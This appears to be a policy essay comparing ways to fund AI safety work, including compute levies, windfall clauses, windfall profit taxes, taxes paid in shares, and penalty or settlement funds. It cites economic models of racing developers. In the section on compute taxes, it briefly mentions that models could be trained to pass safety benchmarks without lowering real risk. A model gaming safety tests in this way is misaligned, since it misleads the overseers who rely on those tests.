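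According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA, all the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants for jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The tax would apply to transactions starting one year after enactment, so even a charge that doesn't depend on profits would take time to produce revenue.

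Senator Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax on data centres to help those most affected by their construction, Gordon and Patel report in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. They complain that lawmakers are debating which tax to choose before deciding what it should achieve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, with the government redistributing the proceeds. Supporters of a safety fund can borrow these designs, but they would have to compete for the revenue with groups that have more voters behind them, such as workers and local communities.

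### Whether dearer computing makes AI safer

A corrective tax on computing makes sense only if less computing means less danger. Using a mathematical model, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that whether this is true depends on how hard it is to make a more capable system safe.

In the model, developers race to build a new AI system. Each buys compute at a set price and divides it between performance and safety. More performance improves a developer's chance of winning, and more safety reduces the chance of a disaster that would cancel the prize and hurt every developer. Two equations describe what the compute produces:

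performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here "safety" means the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly extra compute brings results. The important term is θ, which measures how much safety falls as performance rises. If θ is 2, a 1% gain in performance lowers safety by about 2%, unless the developer spends more on safety to offset this.

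When all developers are alike, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both one half, and cheaper computing lets every developer use four times as much for both safety and performance. Performance doubles, and safety would also double if performance had no effect on it. But with θ at 2, the gain in performance divides safety by four, leaving it at half its starting level. A tax that reversed the change would then increase safety. With θ at 0.5, cheaper computing raises safety by 41%, so the same tax would reduce it.

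Nobody has reliably measured θ for frontier models, so it is not known whether the result's condition for a corrective tax to work holds in practice. Jensen and colleagues did not prove the result in general, but they solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and found that the pattern held in all of them. The model assumes that compute is the only input, that developers cannot enter or leave the race, and that each makes its choice once.

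A levy on the largest training runs would also differ from the uniform price in that result, because it would fall mainly on the leaders. Jensen and colleagues studied unequal prices in the form of subsidies. They found that when higher performance greatly reduces safety, subsidizing the weaker developer is worse than giving the same subsidy to the stronger one, because a closer race pushes both to cut corners on safety. A threshold that spares smaller rivals might have a similar effect, although the study did not test one.

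The model also leaves out how a government might spend the revenue, which matters more for a fund. If the fund paid for safety methods that any developer could use, it would in effect raise A for all of them. That could outweigh any harm from the higher price, if developers did not respond by cutting their own safety spending.

### Collecting computing instead of money

A government could also collect the levy in kind, by making developers set aside computing for safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) provides some indirect support for this. It models a single developer that at first gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. A regulator then moves compute into safety, subject to a limit on how much service customers lose.

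In the main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period of rapid progress, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Those percentages depend on assumptions about the risk, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. The more useful result is that safety research does more good early, because its findings reduce the danger from every later model. A fund that took years to collect its first money would miss some of that benefit.

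In Gan's model, however, the developer keeps the computing, so the case for reserving it does not show that a government fund would use it equally well. Gan also warns that safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research and sometimes advances both safety and capabilities. A developer could therefore meet its quota with work it wanted to do anyway.

Chips also wouldn't cover the main expense of a testing office, which is staff. Payment in kind would suit outside alignment researchers better, since large experiments can cost them more than salaries do. The same Gan paper mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax would raise money that researchers could spend on either computing or staff.

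### Whether taxing an input wastes too much

The main economic objection to a compute tax is that it makes businesses produce things wastefully. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht bases this objection on a result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that under certain conditions a government should tax final consumption and leave the inputs to production untaxed.

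Suppose a hospital can schedule its appointments with $100 of computing or $105 of clerical work. It chooses computing. A 10% tax raises the cost of computing to $110, so the hospital switches to clerks. The same job now uses $5 more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing from it. If the government had taxed the hospital's profits or its patients' bills, the hospital would have kept the cheaper method.

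The cost of the tax can also build up along a supply chain. A developer pays more for training, a software company pays more for the model, and a hospital pays more for the software. Albrecht adds that data centres are a form of capital, and that a tax that discourages companies from building them could reduce wages as well as profits.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, an article for the Brookings Institution, compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They accept a token tax on consumers' use of chatbots, as long as businesses are exempt. They would also tax economic rents, meaning profits above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile, because it would still invest if it lost part of them. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which had no say in the article.)

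The objection is strongest against a high tax. As Economic Forces notes, the waste from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a 5% tax wastes roughly a hundredth as much as a 50% tax on the same base. Albrecht quotes Korinek's remark that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money", which is a serious weakness if the tax is meant to replace income tax or pay everyone a basic income. A safety fund could operate on far less, as the single $28 million levy above suggests.

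The alternatives also have problems. A tax on rents raises nothing from a developer with no profits, although a tax payable in shares could. Exempting businesses from a token tax would leave a large part of AI companies' sales untaxed. Existing tax law also favours computing. Ramzanali puts federal tax breaks for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia at $75 billion in 2025, and a small compute tax would take back only some of that. Removing the breaks would be more direct. According to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Wyden's draft would do so by ending the rule that lets data-centre owners deduct the full cost of equipment immediately.

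Supporters have a stronger reply when the input itself is dangerous. If the hospital's cheaper method released poison into a river, its $100 price would leave out the harm downstream, and a tax equal to that harm would lead the hospital to choose the method with the lower total cost. Albrecht accepts this principle, which economists credit to Arthur Pigou. He doubts that it justifies a tax on computing, because computing also benefits people other than its buyers, for instance through cheaper chips and new inventions. On that view, the right policy could even be a subsidy.

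Both sides are partly right because they are thinking of different kinds of computing. Scheduling appointments or forecasting the weather creates almost no risk of catastrophe, so the reply does not justify a general tax on chips, electricity or tokens. It applies much better to training frontier models. Even for frontier training, FLOP is a crude measure of harm. Two developers that used the same compute would pay the same tax even if one tested its model for months and the other released it immediately. Faivre and Cen consider lower rates for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, but they warn that companies could train their models to pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk.

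A narrow levy on frontier training therefore has the best economic justification. But it also has the fewest payers and is the easiest to avoid by rearranging the taxed activity, so relying on it alone to pay for a fund would be risky.

### Moving the computing abroad

Developers could also avoid the levy by training in another country. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag, 2026) argues that a compute tax would drive investment abroad, and Albrecht expects training to move to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity is cheap. The incentive to move depends on the rate. In the worked example, the levy adds 4% to the cost of training, so a developer would move the run only if the foreign site cost less than 4% more, after allowing for delays, security and the difficulty of finding enough chips. At a rate of 50%, the levy would add 40% and make many more sites worth considering.

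Faivre and Cen recommend that governments adopt such taxes together, so that developers have fewer places to move to avoid them. A large market could also act alone by taxing developers according to where they sell their models. New York's law already regulates developers on this basis. A federal levy could apply to the compute behind any model on sale in the United States. Developers could not then avoid the levy by moving a data centre to Canada, though the tax office would need reliable records from abroad.

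Smaller countries have less power to insist on such a tax. Irwin and colleagues note that when European governments taxed the sales of large digital companies, most of them American, the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs. They suggest that countries form a coalition, most likely with the European Union at its core. Even a coalition would struggle to charge a foreign developer that gives its model away, because there would be no sale to tax and people could run their copies anywhere.

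## The view that the public should share extraordinary profits

Supporters of profit-sharing would wait until AI made a company extraordinarily rich and then claim part of the gain for the public, whereas a compute tax takes money from developers whether or not they ever make a profit. Supporters argue that taxpayers paid for much of the research behind AI, that everybody bears its risks, and that a company earning trillions of dollars can give up a large sum without hardship. Some would rely on a promise the company makes in advance, while others want governments to take a share of the profits or of the company itself.

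### The windfall clause

The best-known promise of this kind is the windfall clause, a binding contract that a company would sign years before it had any extraordinary profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University.

The contract measures the company's yearly profit, before income tax, against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A fixed dollar amount would not work as well, because a profit of $1 trillion would be extraordinary today but might look ordinary if AI made the world economy ten times larger.

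The share the company gives away rises in brackets, as in an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their schedule only as an illustration. The brackets below use the International Monetary Fund's projection of $123.6 trillion for world output this year, as given in Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in 2026 dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket |
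|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $124 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $124 billion to $1.24 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.24 trillion to $12.4 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.4 trillion | 50% |

A company with $2.5 trillion in profit would owe nothing on the first $124 billion, 1% of the next $1.11 trillion and 20% of the remaining $1.26 trillion. The total would be about $264 billion, or 11% of its profit. Because each rate applies only within its own bracket, the company always keeps more by earning more.

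The 1% bracket is mainly for practice. It costs large American companies little, because they already give about that share of their profits to charity. It lets the people who will distribute the money learn on small sums, and a record of payments would help persuade a court that the company meant to be bound.

### What the clause would collect today

A developer would owe nothing if it made a loss, however high its revenue, or if it made a profit of $100 billion. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had profits above the first bracket. Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output.

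Nvidia has since passed the threshold. It reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and $59.7 billion for the quarter before, a total of $125 billion. At the latest quarterly rate, it would earn $261 billion in a year. Nvidia has not signed such a clause, but if it had, it would owe 1% of the $138 billion above the threshold, or about $1.4 billion. The true figure would be somewhat higher because the clause counts profit before tax.

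Still, the $1.4 billion from the bracket meant for practice is more than 16 times what IFP thinks CAISI needs each year for all its duties. A company would have to be almost five times as profitable as Nvidia to reach the 20% bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues set the brackets with world poverty and mass unemployment in mind. A clause written for a safety fund could start at a much lower level of profit and never go above 1%. It would also have to cover chipmakers, because a clause that only AI developers signed would miss the company that now earns the most from the boom.

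### Who would receive the money

The company would make its contract with a separate body, the distributor, which would receive the money and could sue for it. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three versions:

- a fund in which experts in fields such as public health and economics give grants to the projects that do most for human welfare;
- a "Windfall Trust" that treats every living person as an equal beneficiary and can pay them or invest for them;
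- a fund that pays teams to use AI for the United Nations' development goals, such as ending hunger.

To prevent corruption, they would recruit the fund's managers from several countries and bar them from approving grants that mainly benefit their home countries. They also borrow the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's idea of giving an outside party a contractual right to sue a charity's managers for misusing its money. Normally only a state attorney general can bring such a suit, and few have much reason to.

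None of the three versions reserves any money for AI safety. The experts in the first version could choose to fund it, but only if they judged it better value than malaria nets. A government that wanted the clause to fund safety would need a contract that reserves a percentage for it.

### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing is cheap while a windfall looks unlikely. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. By their forecast of world output, it would owe $488 billion a year, and they assume the payments continue forever. They reduce each payment by 10% for every year of waiting, because companies value distant money less, which makes all the payments together worth $65 billion today. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

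In return for sharing extraordinary profits, the company might find it easier to recruit idealistic researchers and might face less pressure for harsh taxes or nationalisation. One precedent is Union Minière, a Belgian company that made so much money from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, but the governor refused it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

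Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signed it. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5 billion, but they were reasonable pay when Facebook was a small company with an uncertain future.

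The expected cost is low only if the windfall is both unlikely and far away. If the same payments had a 10% chance of starting in six years, the same method would put the expected cost at about $259 billion. Signing therefore becomes expensive for the companies whose signatures matter most, those with a clear prospect of a windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that such companies are less likely to sign.

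### A model of the race

A windfall clause could make AI safer even before anyone pays under it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this idea with a mathematical model of companies racing to build an AI system powerful enough to transform society. The model extends an earlier one by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow it down:

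score = capability − safety

If there is no disaster, the company with the highest score wins a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a company minds a rival's victory. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. Losing is therefore as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and as good as winning when e is 0.

When the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

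safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1, where the lead is the gap in capability between it and the runner-up. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader were any more careful, its rival would find it worthwhile to overtake by taking greater risks.

If the winner must give away half the prize, and every company values a donated dollar at 70 cents, the gap between winning and losing shrinks, because the winner keeps less and the loser also values the donations. The rival then has less reason to gamble, so the leader can take more precautions. Its safety rises to 0.68, and the chance of disaster falls to 32%. A pledge of about 68% of the prize would remove the risk. The leader would benefit too, because a smaller but certain prize is worth more to it than a full prize with a 60% chance of disaster.

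Bova and colleagues also consider companies that must decide whether to join before they know who is ahead. In their main example, which has two companies and an enmity of 0.5, the average chance of disaster is about 23% without a windfall clause and zero if both pledge the whole prize. Both gain from joining if they value a donated dollar at least roughly 60% as much as a dollar they keep. With more competitors, the race becomes more dangerous, and companies will join even if they care less about the donations.

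The clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects a signatory from being the only one held back, but it also lets a single refusal block the whole arrangement. A state-backed developer abroad could refuse for reasons unrelated to profit.

Enforcement is a bigger gap. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts, but they assume in their equations that the winner pays. They find that companies rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who is ahead, though the leader would prefer a smaller pledge. This result applies only before the race ends. Once a company has won safely, the promise can no longer affect how it races, and the company would usually be richer if it broke the promise.

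The safety gain also requires far larger pledges than O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. Under their brackets, a company whose profits equal 2% of world output would pay about 10% of those profits. In the example with a lead of 0.2, a 10% pledge lowers the chance of disaster only from 60% to 57%. Their schedule could raise a great deal of money, but in this model it would hardly slow the race.

### Loopholes and broken promises

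Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that a company with a windfall would have an overwhelming incentive to find a loophole. He reasoned that if it made $11 trillion in a year, it could sensibly spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape that year's obligation. Under the illustrative brackets, the payment would be nearer $2 trillion on 2026 figures, but his argument still holds. The contract must be drafted before the windfall exists, perhaps on a budget of $10 million, and the company could later spend many thousands of times as much to escape it. Leike looked for lawsuits with such a large gap in spending and found none. Even when McDonald's spent millions suing two activists for libel in the 1990s, it outspent them by less than a thousand to one.

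One reply is that legal spending brings diminishing returns. A company that has already hired the best lawyers gains little from spending another billion dollars, and the judge and the facts matter more. O'Keefe and colleagues also try to close the obvious loopholes. The contract would count the profits of subsidiaries, so a company could not hide money there. If a company sold its AI system to one that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. They also suggest that a signatory should give the distributor any AI that would help it in court. But they don't claim to have found every loophole, and Leike was concerned about those that nobody has thought of yet.

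OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that companies will keep promises to share extraordinary profits. O'Keefe and colleagues mention its cap on returns as a precedent. The cap limited OpenAI's first investors to 100 times their money, and any excess would have gone to the company's own nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, while it was still making losses. A windfall clause would at least give an outside party a contractual claim to the money.

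The outsider might still struggle to get a useful remedy from a court. In England, the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which cover only losses that both sides could have expected when they signed. If the loss depends on a future event, the judge estimates its probability, and awards nothing if the event is too speculative. A developer could therefore sell its most promising system a few years before it became profitable, and the distributor would have to convince a judge that the system would have earned more than 1% of world output.

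English courts can order a company to do what it promised instead of awarding damages, but they generally refuse if damages would be adequate or if the promise was a pure gift. They also avoid forcing a company to break its contract with an innocent buyer. The developer may therefore do better by breaking its promise, because it would then pay only if it lost in court, and possibly less than the full amount.

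Better drafting could make the clause easier to enforce. The distributor could promise something in return, such as running and publicising the grant programme, so that the clause is no longer a gift. The two sides could have a panel of AI experts value any loss, though the developer would press for sceptics on the panel. Payment in a special class of shares might work better than cash, because English courts sometimes treat shares as irreplaceable and order a company to hand them over.

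O'Keefe and colleagues are more optimistic about American law. They argue that courts would enforce a company's promise even if it got nothing in return, as they often do with pledges to charities, and that shareholders would have only three years from signing to challenge it. But most of their legal analysis concerns shareholders who want to stop a willing company from paying, not the harder case of a distributor trying to collect from an unwilling one.

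### Whether the clause would enrich managers

The essay *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises a different objection, that the clause would give too much power to the people who run AI companies. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company. Without a clause, the executive ultimately gets 10% of the profits to spend. If the company pledges half its profits, that share falls to 5%, but the executive may also direct the pledged half towards favourite causes. Many very rich people would prefer that arrangement, since they have more money than they can spend on themselves and strong opinions about politics.

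Winning the race would then become more attractive to the people who set its pace. A rival executive would also have more to fear from losing, because the winner could spend trillions of dollars on causes the rival hates. This challenges the assumption in the model by Bova and colleagues that winners and losers value the donations equally. If the winner controls the donations, it will value them more than the losers do, so there would still be a reason to race even if the whole prize were pledged.

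Readers of the essay replied that O'Keefe and colleagues would send the money to a trust that the company does not control. The essay's author answered that no company known to have made such a promise had set up a binding trust, and that managers would have great influence over the design of one. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves suggest giving companies a say in the spending to encourage them to sign.

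The essay's remedy is to fix the beneficiaries in advance, preferably the same ones for every company. A public safety fund would suit this well. If every developer's windfall went to the same fund, run by trustees whom none of the developers had chosen, no executive would gain personal control of the money by winning.

### Taxing windfall profits

A government could avoid the problem of broken promises by imposing a windfall profits tax. The purest form, which Korinek and Lockwood favour, taxes only economic rents, meaning profits above a normal return on investment. If a company had invested $100 billion and the law treated 10% as a normal return, its first $10 billion of profit would be exempt. If it made $30 billion, a 40% tax on the remaining $20 billion would raise $8 billion. The same company would owe nothing under the illustrative windfall clause, because its profit would be far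 below the $124 billion threshold.

The normal return is hard to set in a risky industry. If nine AI companies out of ten fail, investors need very high returns from the tenth to break even, and a tax on the survivor alone would discourage them from backing any of the ten. Governments often choose a cruder tax. Britain's levy on North Sea oil and gas producers, introduced in 2022 when energy prices soared, is an extra tax on all their profits there, with no exemption for a normal return.

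O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax has more democratic legitimacy than a private promise and that companies are more likely to pay it. They would let a well-designed tax replace the clause. Otherwise, a company might owe both the tax and the promised payment on the same profits. Because American law limits how much a company can deduct for donations, very high rates could add up to more than 100%.

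They still see two advantages in the clause over a tax. A national tax mostly benefits people in the country that hosts the winning company, and a legislature that waits for a windfall before taxing it will face a company with trillions of dollars to spend on lobbying. The first problem matters less if the money funds safety research, because developers anywhere can use published methods. A legislature could address the second by passing the tax now, while few companies expect to pay it.

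A windfall tax would pay for AI safety only if the law earmarked the revenue for it.

### Taking shares instead of profits

Both the clause and the tax raise nothing from a company without profits, even though its shares can be extremely valuable. *Sharing the Algorithm*, a law article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, therefore proposes a one-time tax that generative AI companies would pay in shares. It justifies the share tax partly on the grounds that millions of copyrighted works were used without permission to build AI.

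Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, put a version of this idea into a bill in June 2026. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, a TIME article, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) say the bill took up their framework. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI would hand over 50% of its equity within 90 days. Someone who owned 10% of the company would in effect be left with 5%.

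The bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI models. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that a company that failed to hand over its shares would still owe them, plus a $1 million penalty. The penalty would be trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the government would have to rely on its power to claim the shares.

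The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a government. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Each year it would spend 5% of its value, or about $350 billion, on direct payments to Americans and on areas such as health care, education and housing. The direct payments alone could exceed $1,000 a person.

The summary does not assign any of this money to AI safety, but the fund's seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and could try to block decisions that endangered people. One seat is for an expert in AI safety and another is for somebody who represents public safety. If Congress redirected 0.1% of the yearly payout to safety work, that would provide $350 million, about four times IFP's estimate for CAISI.

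The payout would gradually reduce the commissioners' voting power. A company that reinvests all its income pays no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

The summary also says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would own half of each company, so a 25% fall in their value would cut its yearly payout from $350 billion to about $263 billion. A testing office that depended on the fund could lose money just when an AI crash also made private companies cut their safety teams.

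A seizure of shares on this scale would end up in court. O'Keefe and colleagues considered public ownership in 2020 and warned that companies could challenge it as a taking of private property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. Sanders's bill calls the seizure an excise tax, and the measure's survival could depend on whether judges agree.

AI companies have proposed milder versions. The bill's summary quotes OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". It also quotes Anthropic's suggestion of national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. OpenAI says its fund is meant to spread wealth to people who own no investments, and this stated purpose doesn't include setting aside money for safety.

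### When the government owns what it regulates

Public ownership would give a government that regulates AI companies a financial interest in their success. Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the government cannot stay neutral towards a company it owns a stake in while also buying from, taxing and investigating it. He thinks the problem is already spreading, because the Trump administration has acquired stakes in steel, rare-earth and chip companies.

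The pressure could be strong under Sanders's bill. If a new safety rule delayed the release of powerful models and lowered the value of every AI company by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 for each American. Voters who had come to expect the money would have a reason to oppose the rule, and so would any politician who had promised them clinics or housing from the proceeds. The pressure would come from the whole electorate, rather than from a regulator's worry about its own budget, as it does under fee funding.

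Defenders of ownership can answer that the votes are worth having. A regulator can only enforce rules that a legislature has passed, whereas an owner of half the shares could oppose a reckless release that broke no law. A government that owned half of every company would also care less which one wins, and might tell them all to slow down. This resembles the shared prize in the model by Bova and colleagues. However, O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a fund actively managing large stakes in competing companies could conflict with antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from coordinating.

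The commissioners' votes would depend on who chose them. Under the bill, the president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would have to promote both public safety and "financial solvency", and the bill's summary does not state which takes priority.

Norway avoids much of the conflict in its oil fund by investing only abroad, mostly in companies that Norwegian authorities do not regulate. An American AI fund could not do the same and still serve its purpose, because most of the companies whose profits it is meant to share are American. DeHaven adds that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds grew out of oil and other resources that their governments already owned or controlled, so neither government had to take shares from private owners.

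O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using non-voting shares if their clause pays in equity. This would stop politicians from running the companies, but the government would still lose money whenever regulation lowered the share price, and it would lack the votes that make ownership useful for safety. Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of other investments would reduce the financial conflict of interest, but it would also give up the votes.

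A fund that paid only for safety could avoid most of these problems by being small. If half of the companies' equity is worth $7 trillion, a tax of 0.1% of all their equity would bring in shares worth $14 billion. An annual payout of 5% would provide $700 million, more than eight times IFP's estimate for CAISI. With such a small stake, the government would have little reason to protect the companies' share prices and almost no power to change how they behave.

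## The view that penalties and public contracts should pay

Technology companies already pay large penalties to governments and receive large sums from government contracts. Supporters of this view would use that money to fund AI safety and resilience instead of creating a new tax. Companies that broke the law would pay for protection against the kind of harm they caused, and companies that sold AI to the government would return a percentage of the price.

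### The case for penalties

A company can avoid a penalty by obeying the law, whereas a compute levy charges careful and careless developers alike. Courts and enforcement agencies already collect penalties, so the legislature doesn't have to decide how much to charge per FLOP or token.

Settlements can bring in large sums. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, obtained $5 billion from Facebook in a 2019 privacy settlement. By IFP's estimate of the cost, that would have funded all of CAISI's duties for almost 60 years. States have since secured $1.4 billion from Meta over facial recognition, and $700 million over its app store and $391.5 million over location tracking from Google.

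*Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (Laroia and Slaiman, 2026) uses these cases to argue that a fine alone does too little. Facebook's share price rose after the company announced its settlement, and within a few years the FTC was trying to reopen its privacy orders over new alleged violations. The $5 billion went to the federal Treasury, where it did nothing specific to protect Facebook's users. Laroia and Slaiman want larger fines and stricter orders, and they would spend the money on helping the public resist the harm.

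### Digital resilience funds

Under a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2026, state attorneys general would put part of their technology settlements into "digital resilience funds". An attorney general is a state's chief law officer and can sue companies on the public's behalf. Many can direct settlement money to outside organisations, as long as the spending fits the purpose of the lawsuit. Victims would receive compensation first, and the fund would get some of what was left.

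More settlements may be coming. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading parents about the safety of its products. Another 41 attorneys general, hundreds of school districts and thousands of individuals have joined federal lawsuits over the design of social media platforms.

Laroia and Slaiman say an independent nonprofit, an existing public foundation or a state grant programme could run a fund, and they consider the choice less important than the principle. They want the fund to have a narrow mandate, and they suggest a list of approved uses, as in the national opioid settlement, and public dashboards that track the spending.

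Most of the money would go to education and research. The fund could run advertising campaigns about manipulative product design, pay schools and libraries to teach people how to spot deepfakes, and tell workers about their rights when employers use AI to hire or monitor them. It could also support independent research on how AI affects behaviour and mental health. When a new risk appeared, it could send out teaching materials before lawmakers and courts had responded.

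Only one item on the list resembles the work of a testing office. Under it, states could pool settlement money to hire technical experts to audit AI products and monitor the market. Laroia and Slaiman do not mention disease surveillance, alignment research or tests for biological weapons.

Adding settlement money to the fund would be difficult, because it has to be spent on something related to the harm in the lawsuit. For example, after Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests, it paid $2.7 billion under a 2016 settlement into an independent trust that replaced old diesel engines and bought cleaner school buses. A settlement over a chatbot that harmed teenagers could similarly pay for mental health research, but hardly for a laboratory that looks for new viruses. The largest technology settlements so far concern privacy, competition and consumer deception, so a fund built from them would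 have plenty of money for digital literacy but little that it could properly spend on catastrophic risk.

### The education fund in the Google case

A federal judge, Amit Mehta, has already refused to order a similar fund. After he ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, the states in the case asked him to make the company pay for a nationwide advertising and education programme. The programme would have told people the outcome of the case and shown them how to switch search engines. A technical committee would have worked out the design and budget later, and might have recommended paying people to try Google's rivals.

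The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) rejected the idea for two reasons, although Mehta saw "some surface appeal" in it. One was that the remedy did not match the offence. Google had broken the law through its contracts with phone makers and browser companies. The states had not shown that those contracts affected what people knew about other search engines, and their own expert offered no such opinion.

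The other reason was that the states presented no evidence of what the campaign would cost or how long it would last. Their lawyer surprised Judge Mehta in closing arguments by suggesting that it would be a "nine-figure campaign", meaning at least $100 million. Mehta refused to impose a remedy with a price "so ill-defined and seemingly boundless".

Laroia and Slaiman draw lessons from the decision for the next attempt. What consumers knew is usually central to a case about deception or a defective product, so the link to public education is easier to prove. The states could also present a budget. The ruling limits only what a judge imposes on an unwilling company, so the parties can still agree on a fund in a settlement. In return, the company can ask for concessions such as a smaller payment or weaker restrictions on its conduct.

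### Where the fines go now

American federal agencies usually can't set up such a fund themselves. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act of 1849, an official who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury "without deduction for any charge or claim". The rule is meant to keep Congress in control of spending, since an agency that could fund itself from its receipts would depend less on appropriations.

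The Office of Legal Counsel's *Allocation of Settlement Proceeds to the National Credit Union Administration* (2024) applies the rule strictly. The Swiss bank UBS had paid the Justice Department $1.435 billion to settle claims over mortgage securities. The credit union regulator asked for up to $250 million of it because its insurance fund had paid out billions after several credit unions failed, at least one of which had bought securities from UBS. The Justice Department had calculated the settlement partly from those losses, yet its lawyers concluded that the whole sum belonged in the Treasury. An agency may keep such money only if a statute expressly lets it keep that type of receipt or if it is recovering money it paid out by mistake. Congress had required these insurance payments, so they did not qualify as mistakes.

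Money from a federal settlement can bypass the Treasury if the company pays an outside organisation directly, because the government never receives it. The Justice Department had concluded in an earlier memo that such payments were lawful if lawyers structured them properly. But in February 2025, the department's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Third-Party Settlements* (2025) barred staff from requiring them except in limited circumstances. A federal AI safety fund that relied on these payments could lose its income whenever a new attorney general opposed the practice.

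The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices banks and lenders, has the kind of statute the credit union regulator lacked. Its penalties go into a Civil Penalty Fund, which the bureau uses to compensate victims who cannot collect from the company that harmed them, even if the penalty came from a different case. If the bureau can't find the victims or paying them is impractical, it may spend the money on consumer education.

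In practice, the CFPB's Civil Penalty Fund has put little money into education. It had collected $3.75 billion by September 2025 and allocated $28.8 million of that, less than 1%, to education, according to the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026). More than a third of the education money later went back into the fund unspent. The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* page lists only two education allocations, in May 2013 and November 2015. The fund pays victims first, and customers of one credit repair business, Lexington Law, still had $694 million of uncompensated losses in 2025. In June of that year the bureau proposed to end education spending from the fund, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Proposes to Eliminate Education Allocations from Civil Penalty Fund* (2025).

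An AI safety fund with the same order of priority could easily receive nothing for years. A legislature could avoid this by reserving a fixed percentage of each penalty for prevention, though victims would sometimes receive less.

European fines can be much larger. Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The article doesn't specify where the money goes. Article 100, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sends fines on the EU's own institutions to the EU's general budget. Antitrust fines go there too. According to the Commission, the EU doesn't earmark that money but uses it to reduce member states' contributions the following year. Fines on AI developers would presumably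 be treated the same way, which would save finance ministries money without adding to funding for safety research.

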